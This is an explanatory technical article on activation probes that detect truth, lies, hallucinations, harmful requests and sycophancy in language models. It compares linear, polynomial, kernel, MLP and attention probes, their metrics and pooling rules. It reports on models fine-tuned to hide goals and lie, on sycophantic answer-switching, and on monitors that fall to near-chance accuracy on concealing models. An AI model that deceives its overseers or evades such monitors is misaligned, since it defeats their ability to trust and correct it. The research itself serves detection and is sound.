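# Linear and nonlinear probes for truth, deception and other safety-relevant concepts in language models

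## Probes, activations and what a linear readout means

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Linguists and computer scientists began using probes around 2015 to study what networks encode about grammar, such as a word's part of speech. Safety researchers have since used them to detect whether a statement is false, a reply is deceptive, or a user is asking for help with an attack. Some of these probes now run in products, including those Google uses to catch requests for cyberattacks sent to its Gemini models, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

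Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation value by a weight and add up the results. Nonlinear probes can also draw curved boundaries or respond to combinations of values, though this extra flexibility doesn't always help.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector's length depends on the model. It is 2,048 in the 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

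Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it read. For the token at position t, layer l does this:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention output + MLP output

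The running vector h is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a shared channel in which information can persist through many layers while later parts add to it. Here, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A 500-token reply in a 60-layer model produces 30,000 activations, so anyone building a probe has to choose which to use. The token's position matters because attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at a sentence's full stop can reflect the whole sentence, unlike the one at its first word.

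### Making a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and labelled each one true or false. They ran the statements through LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they recorded the residual stream at layer 15, at the closing punctuation mark. They chose this location because of an earlier experiment, in which they copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. This was one of the places where copying the activations moved the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

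They then fitted classifiers to a random 80% of the statements and kept the rest for testing. The commonest choice for this step is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and σ converts the weighted sum plus b into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts only w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

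A probe needs to be tested on held-out texts. With thousands of weights, it can separate a few hundred training examples under almost any labeling, so high accuracy on the training set is weak evidence that it detects the concept. A test on held-out texts from the same dataset is called in-distribution. A test on a different kind of text, such as statements about Spanish translations when the probe was trained on statements about cities, is called out-of-distribution and is usually harder.

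In use, a probe gives each new text a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system refuses, issues a warning or sends the text to a larger model for review. Probes are attractive because they add little compute, since the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model judge the same prompts.

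### The linear representation hypothesis

The weights w of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. The score measures how far an activation lies along that direction, and the threshold divides the space in two with a flat boundary. So a linear probe works only if the two classes lie mostly on opposite sides of some flat boundary. If one class forms a ring around the other, for example, no choice of weights will separate them.

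The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of the input as directions. The idea is older than today's models. In word vectors from the early 2010s, the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", suggesting that gender was represented as a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the modern version. They count 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

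The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction. This looks false, because some language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because any counterexample can be one of the other features. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and their survey illustrates why with a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers probed the model for the colour of each piece. Linear probes for black against white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. The first result could have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code, but the researchers had probed for the wrong concept.

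Linear probes became the default because the linear representation hypothesis, if it holds, implies that they are enough. Their results are also easier to interpret. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, points out that a multilayer probe can compute the target itself, which makes it hard to tell what information was already in the activations. For truth, there is also a proposed explanation of how a linear encoding could arise. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false linearly. This is one possible route in a toy setting,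 though the paper also reports supporting experiments in pretrained models.

In much of the literature, researchers have nonetheless assumed the hypothesis without testing it. Lee and colleagues note that a researcher who never tries a nonlinear probe cannot rule out that one would have done better.

### Five targets and where their labels come from

Papers on truth, lying and hallucination often cite each other as though they studied one thing. Their labels show otherwise.

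The simplest target for a probe is whether a statement is false. Marks and Tegmark restricted this to plain factual claims, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and labeled them using known facts. The main danger is that the probe might learn how probable a sentence is instead, since true sentences are often probable. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, where the link between truth and probability reverses. For example, "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false.

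A model's wrong answer is usually called a hallucination, though usage varies a great deal. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, count any error the model generates. They label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, so the labels apply only to that model's answers and another model needs new ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, look for invented names, dates and citations inside long replies. They used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label these entities. In a test with planted errors, it caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

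In the narrow sense, a model deceives when it asserts something it believes to be false, but it is hard to establish what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ask each question under a neutral prompt and keep only those the model answers correctly. They then count a false answer as a lie if the model gives it under a prompt that encourages lying. But a role-play prompt might change the model's belief along with its answer.

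In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence, the model gives a different answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or its training instilled the belief. Under the first, the transcript is enough to decide whether a statement is a lie, but under the other two it may not be. For example, two models can deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them is lying. Fine-tuning a model to say false things also doesn't guarantee that it is lying when it says them. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built to have hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

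**A request is harmful.** This label describes what the user wants, regardless of how the model replies. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) assembled 92,000 examples across 13 categories of risk, most of them synthetic. GPT-4 checked many of the labels, and OpenAI's moderation service labelled prompts taken from real conversations. For the test set, three people judged each item. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process?", are easy for a person to judge but hard for a classifier. Others depend on policy, because a request from someone defending a network can look very much like one from someone attacking it.

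A reply is sycophantic when it defers to the user against the facts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies one form, in which the model answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" A second language model judges whether each answer is correct. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) adds a form with no fact at stake, in which the model drops a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. GPT-5 labelled the conversations in this second paper, and a human checker agreed on 88 of 100.

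These categories overlap but are not identical. A model that gives the wrong location for a city by mistake has hallucinated but not lied. A model that is told to answer incorrectly and puts Paris in Egypt has produced a false statement by following instructions. A model that changes a correct answer when a user doubts it may or may not still encode the right answer.

The labels also limit what a comparison of probes can show. If two labellers disagree on one item in eight, a one-point gap between a linear and a nonlinear probe may arise because the nonlinear probe, being more flexible, has also learned the labeller's habits.

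### Scores and thresholds

At any threshold, recall is the share of true positives that the probe flags, for instance the share of deceptive replies it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless or honest texts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved it. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers often report it because it summarizes a probe's performance in one number, but it can make a probe look better than it is.

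Take 100 deceptive replies and 1,000 honest ones, and suppose the probe ranks them as follows. Ten deceptive replies come top. Next come 50 honest replies that happen to look suspicious, perhaps because they contain fiction. The other 90 deceptive replies follow, and the remaining 950 honest ones come last. Ten deceptive replies beat all 1,000 honest replies and 90 beat 950, which makes 95,500 of the 100,000 possible pairs. The AUROC is 0.955, which sounds excellent. Now set a threshold:

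| False-positive rate allowed | Honest replies flagged | Deceptive replies caught | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 50 | 100 | 100% | 0.80 |

The probe is an excellent detector if the operator can tolerate 5% false alarms, but it misses nine lies in ten if the limit is 1%. F1 also depends on how common the target is. If only one reply in a thousand were deceptive, the same probe at the 5% setting would raise about 50 false alarms for every lie it caught, and its F1 would fall from 0.80 to about 0.04, while its AUROC and recall would not change.

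For monitoring, the useful figure is often recall at a fixed false-positive rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, its probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in sessions it had not trained on. Such a figure applies to new data only if the threshold still suits that data. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, then tested the probes on models fine-tuned to conceal things. One probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, so its scores still carried information, but its median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag) was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for chance.

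### Two questions to keep apart

A practical reason to compare linear and nonlinear probes is to find out which better detects the target at an acceptable false-positive rate, on the data it will be used on. Any classifier can be used for this, and a nonlinear probe is no worse as a detector if it does some of the computation itself.

The comparison is also hard to interpret as evidence about the model, because a probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a long dispute over how complex a probe should be. Some researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one may infer features the network never uses. Others recommend the most complex probe available, arguing that it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on random labels,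 which it can only memorise, and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. In their tests, the difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, so some of the nonlinear probes' success may have been memorisation.

High accuracy in a linear or nonlinear probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes for sycophancy on the MLP outputs of Gemma-3, a small open model from Google, and reached 97.3% accuracy at the best layer. They then pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction to make it keep its answer when a user challenged it. Accuracy after the challenge fell slightly, from 42.6% to 39.6%. Steering a few attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, in the same way raised it to 53.6%. The MLP result doesn't prove that the model ignores the probe's direction,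 since steering can fail for other reasons, such as a push of the wrong size, but it does show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee successful steering.

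## Linear, polynomial, kernel and MLP classifiers on a single activation

The simplest probes compute a score s from one activation vector h, taken at one token or averaged over several. The classifiers below differ in the decision boundaries they can represent and in how many parameters must be fitted. The parameter counts assume that h has 4,096 coordinates, as in Mistral-7B.

### Mass-mean and logistic regression

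The mass-mean probe needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ₊, average those of the negative examples to get μ₋, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

s = θ·h

A common threshold is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, as used in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). Logistic regression instead fits its weights to the labels, and the two methods can give very different directions.

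Suppose activations have only two coordinates. A true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one subtracts it, while an unrelated feature, such as the topic, adds or subtracts (3, 3). True statements then sit at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction runs along the first coordinate and matches the truth direction. But with the threshold at zero, it misclassifies half the cases, because the topic affects the score more than truth does. Logistic regression finds a direction close to (1, −1), about 45 degrees from the truth direction. This direction classifies every statement correctly because it cancels the topic, scoring true statements +1 and false ones −1.

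Marks and Tegmark describe this as a weakness of logistic regression for finding the direction a model uses. They shifted activations in LLaMA-2-13B along each probe's direction to make the model treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55).

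For classification, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean probe with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how coordinates vary together within each class:

s = θ·Σ⁻¹h

This is linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. If both classes share the same covariance, it gives the same direction as logistic regression with unlimited data. The probe has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and a threshold), but fitting it requires estimating about 8.4 million distinct entries in Σ. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reduces that number by compressing the activations to 200 dimensions before applying the correction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) analyses another remedy, adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ. The larger the constant, the closer the result is to the plain mass-mean direction.

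*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests these probes alongside a linear support vector machine, which uses the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. All of these methods use a flat boundary and differ only in where they put it.

A linear probe is provably enough when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that no score then has a higher AUROC than the covariance-corrected linear one. If the covariances differ, the best score also contains squares and products of coordinates, which a quadratic probe can supply.

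### Quadratic probes

A quadratic probe adds a weighted sum over pairs of coordinates:

s = b + w·h + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ

The matrix W holds a weight for each pair of coordinates, including each coordinate paired with itself. In two dimensions the boundary can be an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or a pair of lines, and in more dimensions it takes the corresponding forms. Some papers call a version with only the pair terms a "bilinear probe".

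Two small examples show what those terms add. In the first, the activation contains two features, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The label is positive when the features match, which is when their product ab is +1.

| a | b | Label | Linear score a + b | Product score ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | positive | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | positive | −2 | +1 |
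| +1 | −1 | negative | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | negative | 0 | −1 |

Under the linear score a + b, one positive case scores above both negatives and the other scores below both, so the AUROC is 0.5. Other weights give the same AUROC because one positive case always scores as far above the probe's constant term as the other scores below it, and the same is true of the two negatives. Whichever pair is more spread out, the positive case scores higher in exactly half the comparisons, counting a tie as half. The product score has an AUROC of 1.

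A probe with an AUROC of 0.5 can still beat chance at a particular threshold. If it flags only scores above 1, it catches the first case, misses the second and correctly passes the other two, so it classifies three of the four correctly. Logistic regression won't find this solution, because its loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, is lowest when both weights are zero. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) hid two such features in 64-dimensional vectors and found a balanced accuracy of 0.501 for a linear probe and 1.000 for a full quadratic probe.

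A developer monitoring a model for safety might want to flag two kinds of mistake, complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. Identifying these mistakes requires information about both the request and the response. Lee and Kondor gave classifiers one score for the risk of the prompt and one for refusal in the response. A linear combination of the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and adding their product raised it to 0.976. The linear result is well above chance (0.5), presumably because real scores are graded and the four combinations of request type and response type aren't equally common.

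Many combinations of true/false statements can be classified without multiplying their scores. For example, "both a and b are true" is a linear label because, with true as 1 and false as 0, a + b exceeds 1 only when both are true. Lee and Kondor checked this in two small open models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, using texts that declared three statements A, B and C true or false. They trained a linear probe for each statement and then combined the three scores. Linear combinations were enough for "all three are true" and "most are true" at every layer they tested. "Exactly one of A and B is true" needed products of two scores. Detecting whether an odd number of the three statements were true needed products of all three scores, and without them the AUROC never passed 0.68.

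The second example codes a concept by the length of the activation. Say harmful requests produce vectors of length 3 and harmless ones vectors of length 1, with every direction equally likely. For every activation there is an equally likely one pointing the opposite way, so each class's linear scores spread evenly around b, and the AUROC is again 0.5. A quadratic probe can set Wᵢⱼ to 1 when i = j and to 0 otherwise. Its score is then the sum of the squared coordinates, which is 9 for every harmful request and 1 for every harmless one. (Rescaling all activations to the same length before probing would destroy this signal for any classifier.)

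Here too the linear probe is slightly useful. In 4,096 dimensions, its scores follow a bell curve for each class, and the curve for harmful requests is three times as wide as the curve for harmless ones. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests would catch about 22% of harmful ones.

Full quadratic probes are hard to train because they need a weight for every pair of coordinates, and an activation with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, distinct pairs. Lee and Kondor trained one to tell singular from plural words using activations with only 512 coordinates. Training took 44 minutes, against 38 seconds for a linear probe, and the quadratic probe was no more accurate (0.917 against 0.919). At 768 coordinates, training didn't finish within their computing budget.

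Keeping only a few of the pairs would take less computation, but the choice of pairs then depends on the coordinate system, which is partly arbitrary. Mixing the coordinates of a model's last layer and undoing the mixing in the weights that read it leaves every output unchanged. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes consists of weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of terms, and every such change of coordinates leaves the family unchanged, then it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and full quadratics degree 2. In their test, a full quadratic rewritten in new coordinates gave the same scores to within rounding error, while a probe restricted to its original 50 terms failed completely. The theorem doesn't cover MLPs, which aren't weighted sums of a fixed list of terms. The argument that coordinates are arbitrary is also exact only for the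 last layer, and most probes read earlier ones.

### The truncated polynomial classifier

A better way to save parameters is to limit W's rank, which means building it from a few directions. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, do this and extend the idea beyond pairs. Their truncated polynomial classifier has the form:

s = b + w·h + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)² + Σᵣ λ′ᵣ(u′ᵣ·h)³ + …

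Each uᵣ is a direction in activation space and each λᵣ is a weight. The number of directions per term is the rank R, which is 64 in the main experiments. For a 4,096-dimensional activation, the squared term needs 64 × 4,096 direction entries and 64 weights, or about 262,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million. The saving is larger for the third-order term, which in full would have about 11.5 billion distinct triples.

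They train it in stages:

1. Fit an ordinary linear probe by logistic regression. This supplies b and w, which then stay frozen.
2. Add the squared term and fit only its directions and weights, so that the whole sum so far matches the labels as well as possible. Freeze those as well.
3. Add the cubed term with 64 new directions, fit it in the same way, and continue up to the fifth power.

Each stage therefore only corrects the score from the earlier stages, and users can stop after any term. When Oldfield and colleagues instead trained all five terms together, the shortened versions were unreliable because they had not been trained to work alone.

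An operator can fix the number of terms in advance or let it depend on the input. If it depends on the input, the classifier first converts the linear score into a probability. With a cutoff of 0.1, it stops once the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and otherwise adds the next term until none remain. A prompt with a probability of 0.97 therefore needs only the linear score, while one at 0.6 goes on to the squared term. Most prompts are easy, so the average amount of computation stays close to that of a linear probe. On WildGuardMix, the harmful-request data from the *WildGuard* project, this adaptive method often matched the full polynomial.

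The low rank has a price. A single squared direction can't represent the product of two different directions in general, because that takes two squares:

(u·h)(v·h) = ¼[((u + v)·h)² − ((u − v)·h)²]

Oldfield and colleagues found that rank-1 terms often did not reliably improve on the linear probe, and they suggest a rank of at least about 32. Lee and Kondor got most of the available gain from rank 1, but their rank-1 term is a product of two directions, which would count as rank 2 in Oldfield and colleagues' notation. They also applied it mainly to a few dozen scores from existing linear probes, a much smaller search space than thousands of raw coordinates.

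Rank also matters in the vector-length example, because a rank-64 squared term measures length in only 64 of the 4,096 dimensions. That is enough to detect a ninefold difference in squared length, but it would make a difference of a few per cent hard to detect.

Oldfield and colleagues also present the polynomial as easier to interpret than an MLP, because its score splits exactly into contributions from single coordinates, pairs of coordinates and so on. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the polynomial truncated after its squared term gave a score of 18.11, but the most influential pairs contributed only about 0.005 each. They acknowledge that a breakdown into thousands of tiny contributions explains little to a human reader.

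### Kernel probes

A kernel probe scores a new activation by its similarity to the training examples h₁, h₂ and so on. With the radial basis function, the commonest measure of similarity, the score is:

s = b + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ|h − hᵢ|²)

Each training example contributes a bump centred on its activation, which raises the score nearby if the example is positive and lowers it if the example is negative. Fitting chooses the weight αᵢ of each bump. A support vector machine sets many of these weights to zero, so mainly the examples near the decision boundary contribute to the score.

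For the product label, a kernel classifier can place one bump on each of the four cases, weighted +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones, with γ = 1. At (+1, +1), the bump on that case contributes 1, the bumps on the two negative cases subtract 0.018 each, and the bump on the distant positive case adds almost nothing, for a total of 0.96. The other positive case also scores 0.96, and both negative cases score −0.96.

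With enough examples, the boundary can take almost any shape, including several separate regions. The researcher controls its smoothness by setting γ. A very small γ makes the bumps so wide that they merge, while a very large one isolates each example in its own region, so the probe memorises its training set. Memory and computation also grow with the number of examples the probe keeps. With 10,000 examples, it stores about 41 million activation values and measures 10,000 distances for every new text. If a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest, they dominate the distances unless the researcher rescales them first.

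Kernels can also give a quadratic probe. The kernel (1 + h·hᵢ)² does this without listing every pairwise product of activation dimensions. Oldfield and colleagues point out that this method doesn't compute the polynomial's terms separately, so evaluation can't stop early after the lower-order terms.

Researchers have used kernel probes more for grammar than for safety. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) modified a linear probe that recovers a sentence's grammatical tree from distances between its words' activations. They made it non-linear with a radial basis function, which added no parameters. With regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), the new probe beat the linear one in all six languages they tested. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) uses the term "radial basis function" differently, for a function that takes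 one transformed activation and no training example, so it depends only on that vector's length.

### MLP probes

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines what is left:

s = b + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, uⱼ·h + cⱼ)

Each j is a hidden unit, and fitting adjusts all the u, c and v values together with b. The boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and more units allow more pieces. Two units are enough for the product label:

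s = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1

Here a and b are the two features again. When they match, one of the units outputs 2 and the score is +1; otherwise both units output 0 and the score is −1. For the vector-length concept, an MLP approximates the round boundary with flat pieces.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use an MLP probe with a hidden layer of 256 units on a single activation. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, the probe has about 1.05 million parameters, almost the same number as a fifth-order truncated polynomial of rank 64.

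| Probe | Boundary | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean or logistic regression | Flat | 4,097 |
| Full quadratic term | Curved | 8,390,656 |
| Rank-64 quadratic term | Curved, using at most 64 directions | 262,208 |
| Fifth-order truncated polynomial, rank 64 | Curved, with more bends | 1,052,929 |
| Radial basis function, 10,000 examples kept | Almost any shape | 10,001, plus 41 million stored values |
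| MLP, 256 hidden units | Flat pieces joined together | 1,049,089 |

The two quadratic rows leave out the linear part, which adds another 4,097.

A probe's parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard it is to fit. Logistic regression has no local optima worse than the global one, so any sound fitting method reaches an equally good solution. An MLP's fit depends on its random starting weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different probes.

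### When the more flexible probe loses

A polynomial probe with its higher terms set to zero is a linear probe. An MLP can reproduce any linear score exactly with two hidden ReLU units, since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, and units with a smooth activation function can come very close. A flexible probe therefore can't do worse than a linear one if it is fitted perfectly on unlimited data like the data it will be used on. If it does worse in practice, either something went wrong in the fitting or the test data differed from the training data, so the result isn't evidence that the concept is linear.

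An MLP probe sometimes failed to fit well in Lee and Kondor's experiments, even though the information it needed was present. They reduced the activations of Pythia-70m to 29 coordinates, re-expressed them in 20 random coordinate systems that all held the same information, and refitted several probes in each system to detect combinations of grammatical features. The linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.969 and barely changed between systems. A quadratic probe averaged 0.985, so the activations contained some nonlinear signal. An MLP with a matched number of parameters averaged only 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across the systems.

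When training data is limited, a larger nonlinear probe can also overfit and do worse than a smaller one. Lee and Kondor combined 60 scores from simple probes on Pythia-410m to predict whether a subject and verb agree in number. A linear combination scored 0.755, a full quadratic 0.872 and a single product of two directions 0.955. The full quadratic did worse than the single product even though it includes that product as a special case and scored at least 0.995 on its training data.

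An MLP's advantage over a linear probe on held-out data may not carry over to a separate test set. On WildGuardMix, Oldfield and colleagues' MLP for the open model Qwen3-30B beat the linear probe by 1.8 points of F1 on a held-out part of the training data but was 0.05 points behind on the test set.

The formulas suggest one reason why changed data might hurt some probes more than others. If an activation doubles in length, a linear probe's w·h doubles, but a fifth-power term grows 32-fold, so a term that made only a small correction in training can dominate the score on unfamiliar text. With a radial basis function kernel, the kernel terms shrink towards zero far from all the training examples, so every text there gets roughly the score b.

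Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained a logistic and a low-rank quadratic probe on 1,000 examples from one collection of lies and tested them on others. In one test, models lied about themselves, for instance about whether they were human. At the deeper of two layers in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and the quadratic probe 0.67. In Gemma-2-27B, with a broader mix of lies in the training set, the quadratic probe scored slightly higher than the logistic one, 0.69 against 0.67. The small training set and the change of data could each explain the quadratic probe's lower score in Mistral, and this experiment can't separate them.

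## Combining evidence across tokens and layers

The classifiers above score one activation at a time, but an operator usually wants a single score for a whole text. The rule that produces this score is called pooling, and it can matter more than the classifier. Kramár and colleagues changed only the pooling rule of a linear probe that detects cyberattack requests to Gemini. Instead of averaging over all tokens, they took the maximum of a moving average. The share of attacks the probe missed in very long prompts fell from 99% to under 2%, but the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%.

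### Fixed pooling rules

Suppose a linear probe gives the token at position t the score zₜ = w·hₜ + b, and the text has n tokens. These are the common ways to combine the scores:

| Rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | zₙ |
| Mean | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n |
| Maximum | the largest zₜ |
| Rolling window | the largest average over k neighbouring tokens |
| Moving average | the largest mₜ, where mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ |
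| Softmax | Σₜ aₜzₜ, where aₜ = exp(zₜ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/φ) |

The last-token rule relies on the language model's own attention to bring the evidence to the last token, which it may not do.

For a linear probe, averaging the per-token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. This isn't true of an MLP probe, so "an MLP with mean pooling" can refer to two different classifiers.

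Maximum pooling uses only the highest token score. The rolling window reduces the influence of any single token by averaging over neighbouring tokens. The window is 40 tokens long in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), 16 in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) and 10 in Kramár and colleagues' work. The moving average has a similar effect but stores only one number between tokens. Softmax pooling gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and the temperature φ controls how much more. The result approaches the maximum as φ nears zero and the mean as φ becomes very large.

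A probe fitted under one rule for combining tokens may do worse under another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted directions at the last token and then took the maximum score over all tokens, which lowered AUROC. Activations at other tokens can have different averages and spreads, so a direction that separates the classes at the end of a text may give high scores in the middle that are unrelated to the class. The paper did not try maximum pooling with a probe fitted on every token, so its result doesn't rule out that combination.

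### Attention probes

An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, introduced the version with a single set of weights, as a minor part of a paper on another method. It has two learned vectors, a query q and a value v:

aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

s = b + Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ)

The number q·hₜ is the token's attention logit. The weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the tokens' values v·hₜ, plus a constant.

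McKenzie and colleagues show how the two vectors interact in a probe for high-stakes conversations, where the model's output could have serious consequences. In a message about laundering money, "money" and "launder" had both high values and high attention, so the probe classified the message as high-stakes. In another message, "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" had low values and received more attention, so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

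For activations with 4,096 coordinates, this probe has 8,193 parameters, about twice as many as a linear probe. It also takes little compute to run while the model generates text. Kramár and colleagues point out that the program only needs to keep running totals of exp(q·hₜ) and exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ), and divide the second by the first.

Mean pooling is the special case q = 0, and softmax pooling is the case where v = w and q = w/φ.

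A multi-head attention probe runs several of these in parallel and adds the results:

s = b + Σₖ Σₜ aₖₜ(vₖ·hₜ)

Each head k has its own query and value, so one might respond to dangerous nouns and another to signs of fiction. EleutherAI, a research group, also adds a learned multiple of the token's position to each logit. A large enough multiple puts all the weight on the last token, so last-token pooling is another special case.

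### Linear in each token, nonlinear in the whole text

An attention probe computes two linear scores from each token's activation h. It uses q·h to set the token's attention weight, then averages v·h across tokens using those weights. For a one-token text, the weight is always 1, so the probe is exactly the linear probe b + v·h. With more tokens, the weights depend on the activations, so the score for the whole text is nonlinear. If an attention probe beats a mean-pooled linear probe, the reason may simply be that it combines tokens better.

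Suppose a text is harmful if any token scores above 5 on some direction. Each activation then stores the concept linearly, but the text's label is a nonlinear function of the token scores. A harmless text whose tokens all score 1 has a mean of 1, while a harmful text with one token at 10 and 999 at −0.1 has a mean of about −0.09, so mean pooling ranks the two texts in the wrong order. Maximum pooling ranks them correctly using the same linear scores, and attention can too.

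The opposite mistake is also possible, because attention can compute a product inside one token when other tokens are present. The earlier label, for example, is positive when two features a and b, each +1 or −1, match. Suppose one token contains both features and 99 other tokens contain zeros. One head can use a as its logit and b as its value, while a second uses −a and −b. Their outputs sum to +0.023 when the features match and −0.023 when they don't, so every positive example scores above every negative one. On a text of one token, the heads cancel and the score is always zero.

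An attention probe's gain doesn't show whether the concept is linear in each activation. A cleaner test is to keep the pooling rule fixed and change only the classifier, or to compare classifiers at one chosen token. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) makes part of this comparison for safety labels, using activations from layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B. It compares linear readouts that use mean, softmax or attention pooling with an MLP applied to the mean activation. The attention probe performed best on safety, so in that small model, learning which tokens to read helped more than adding a nonlinear classifier after averaging them.

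### Results on texts of ordinary length

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules (attention and every rule in the table except the moving average) on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. They trained on about 8,000 synthetic messages and tested on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The labels came from GPT-4o.

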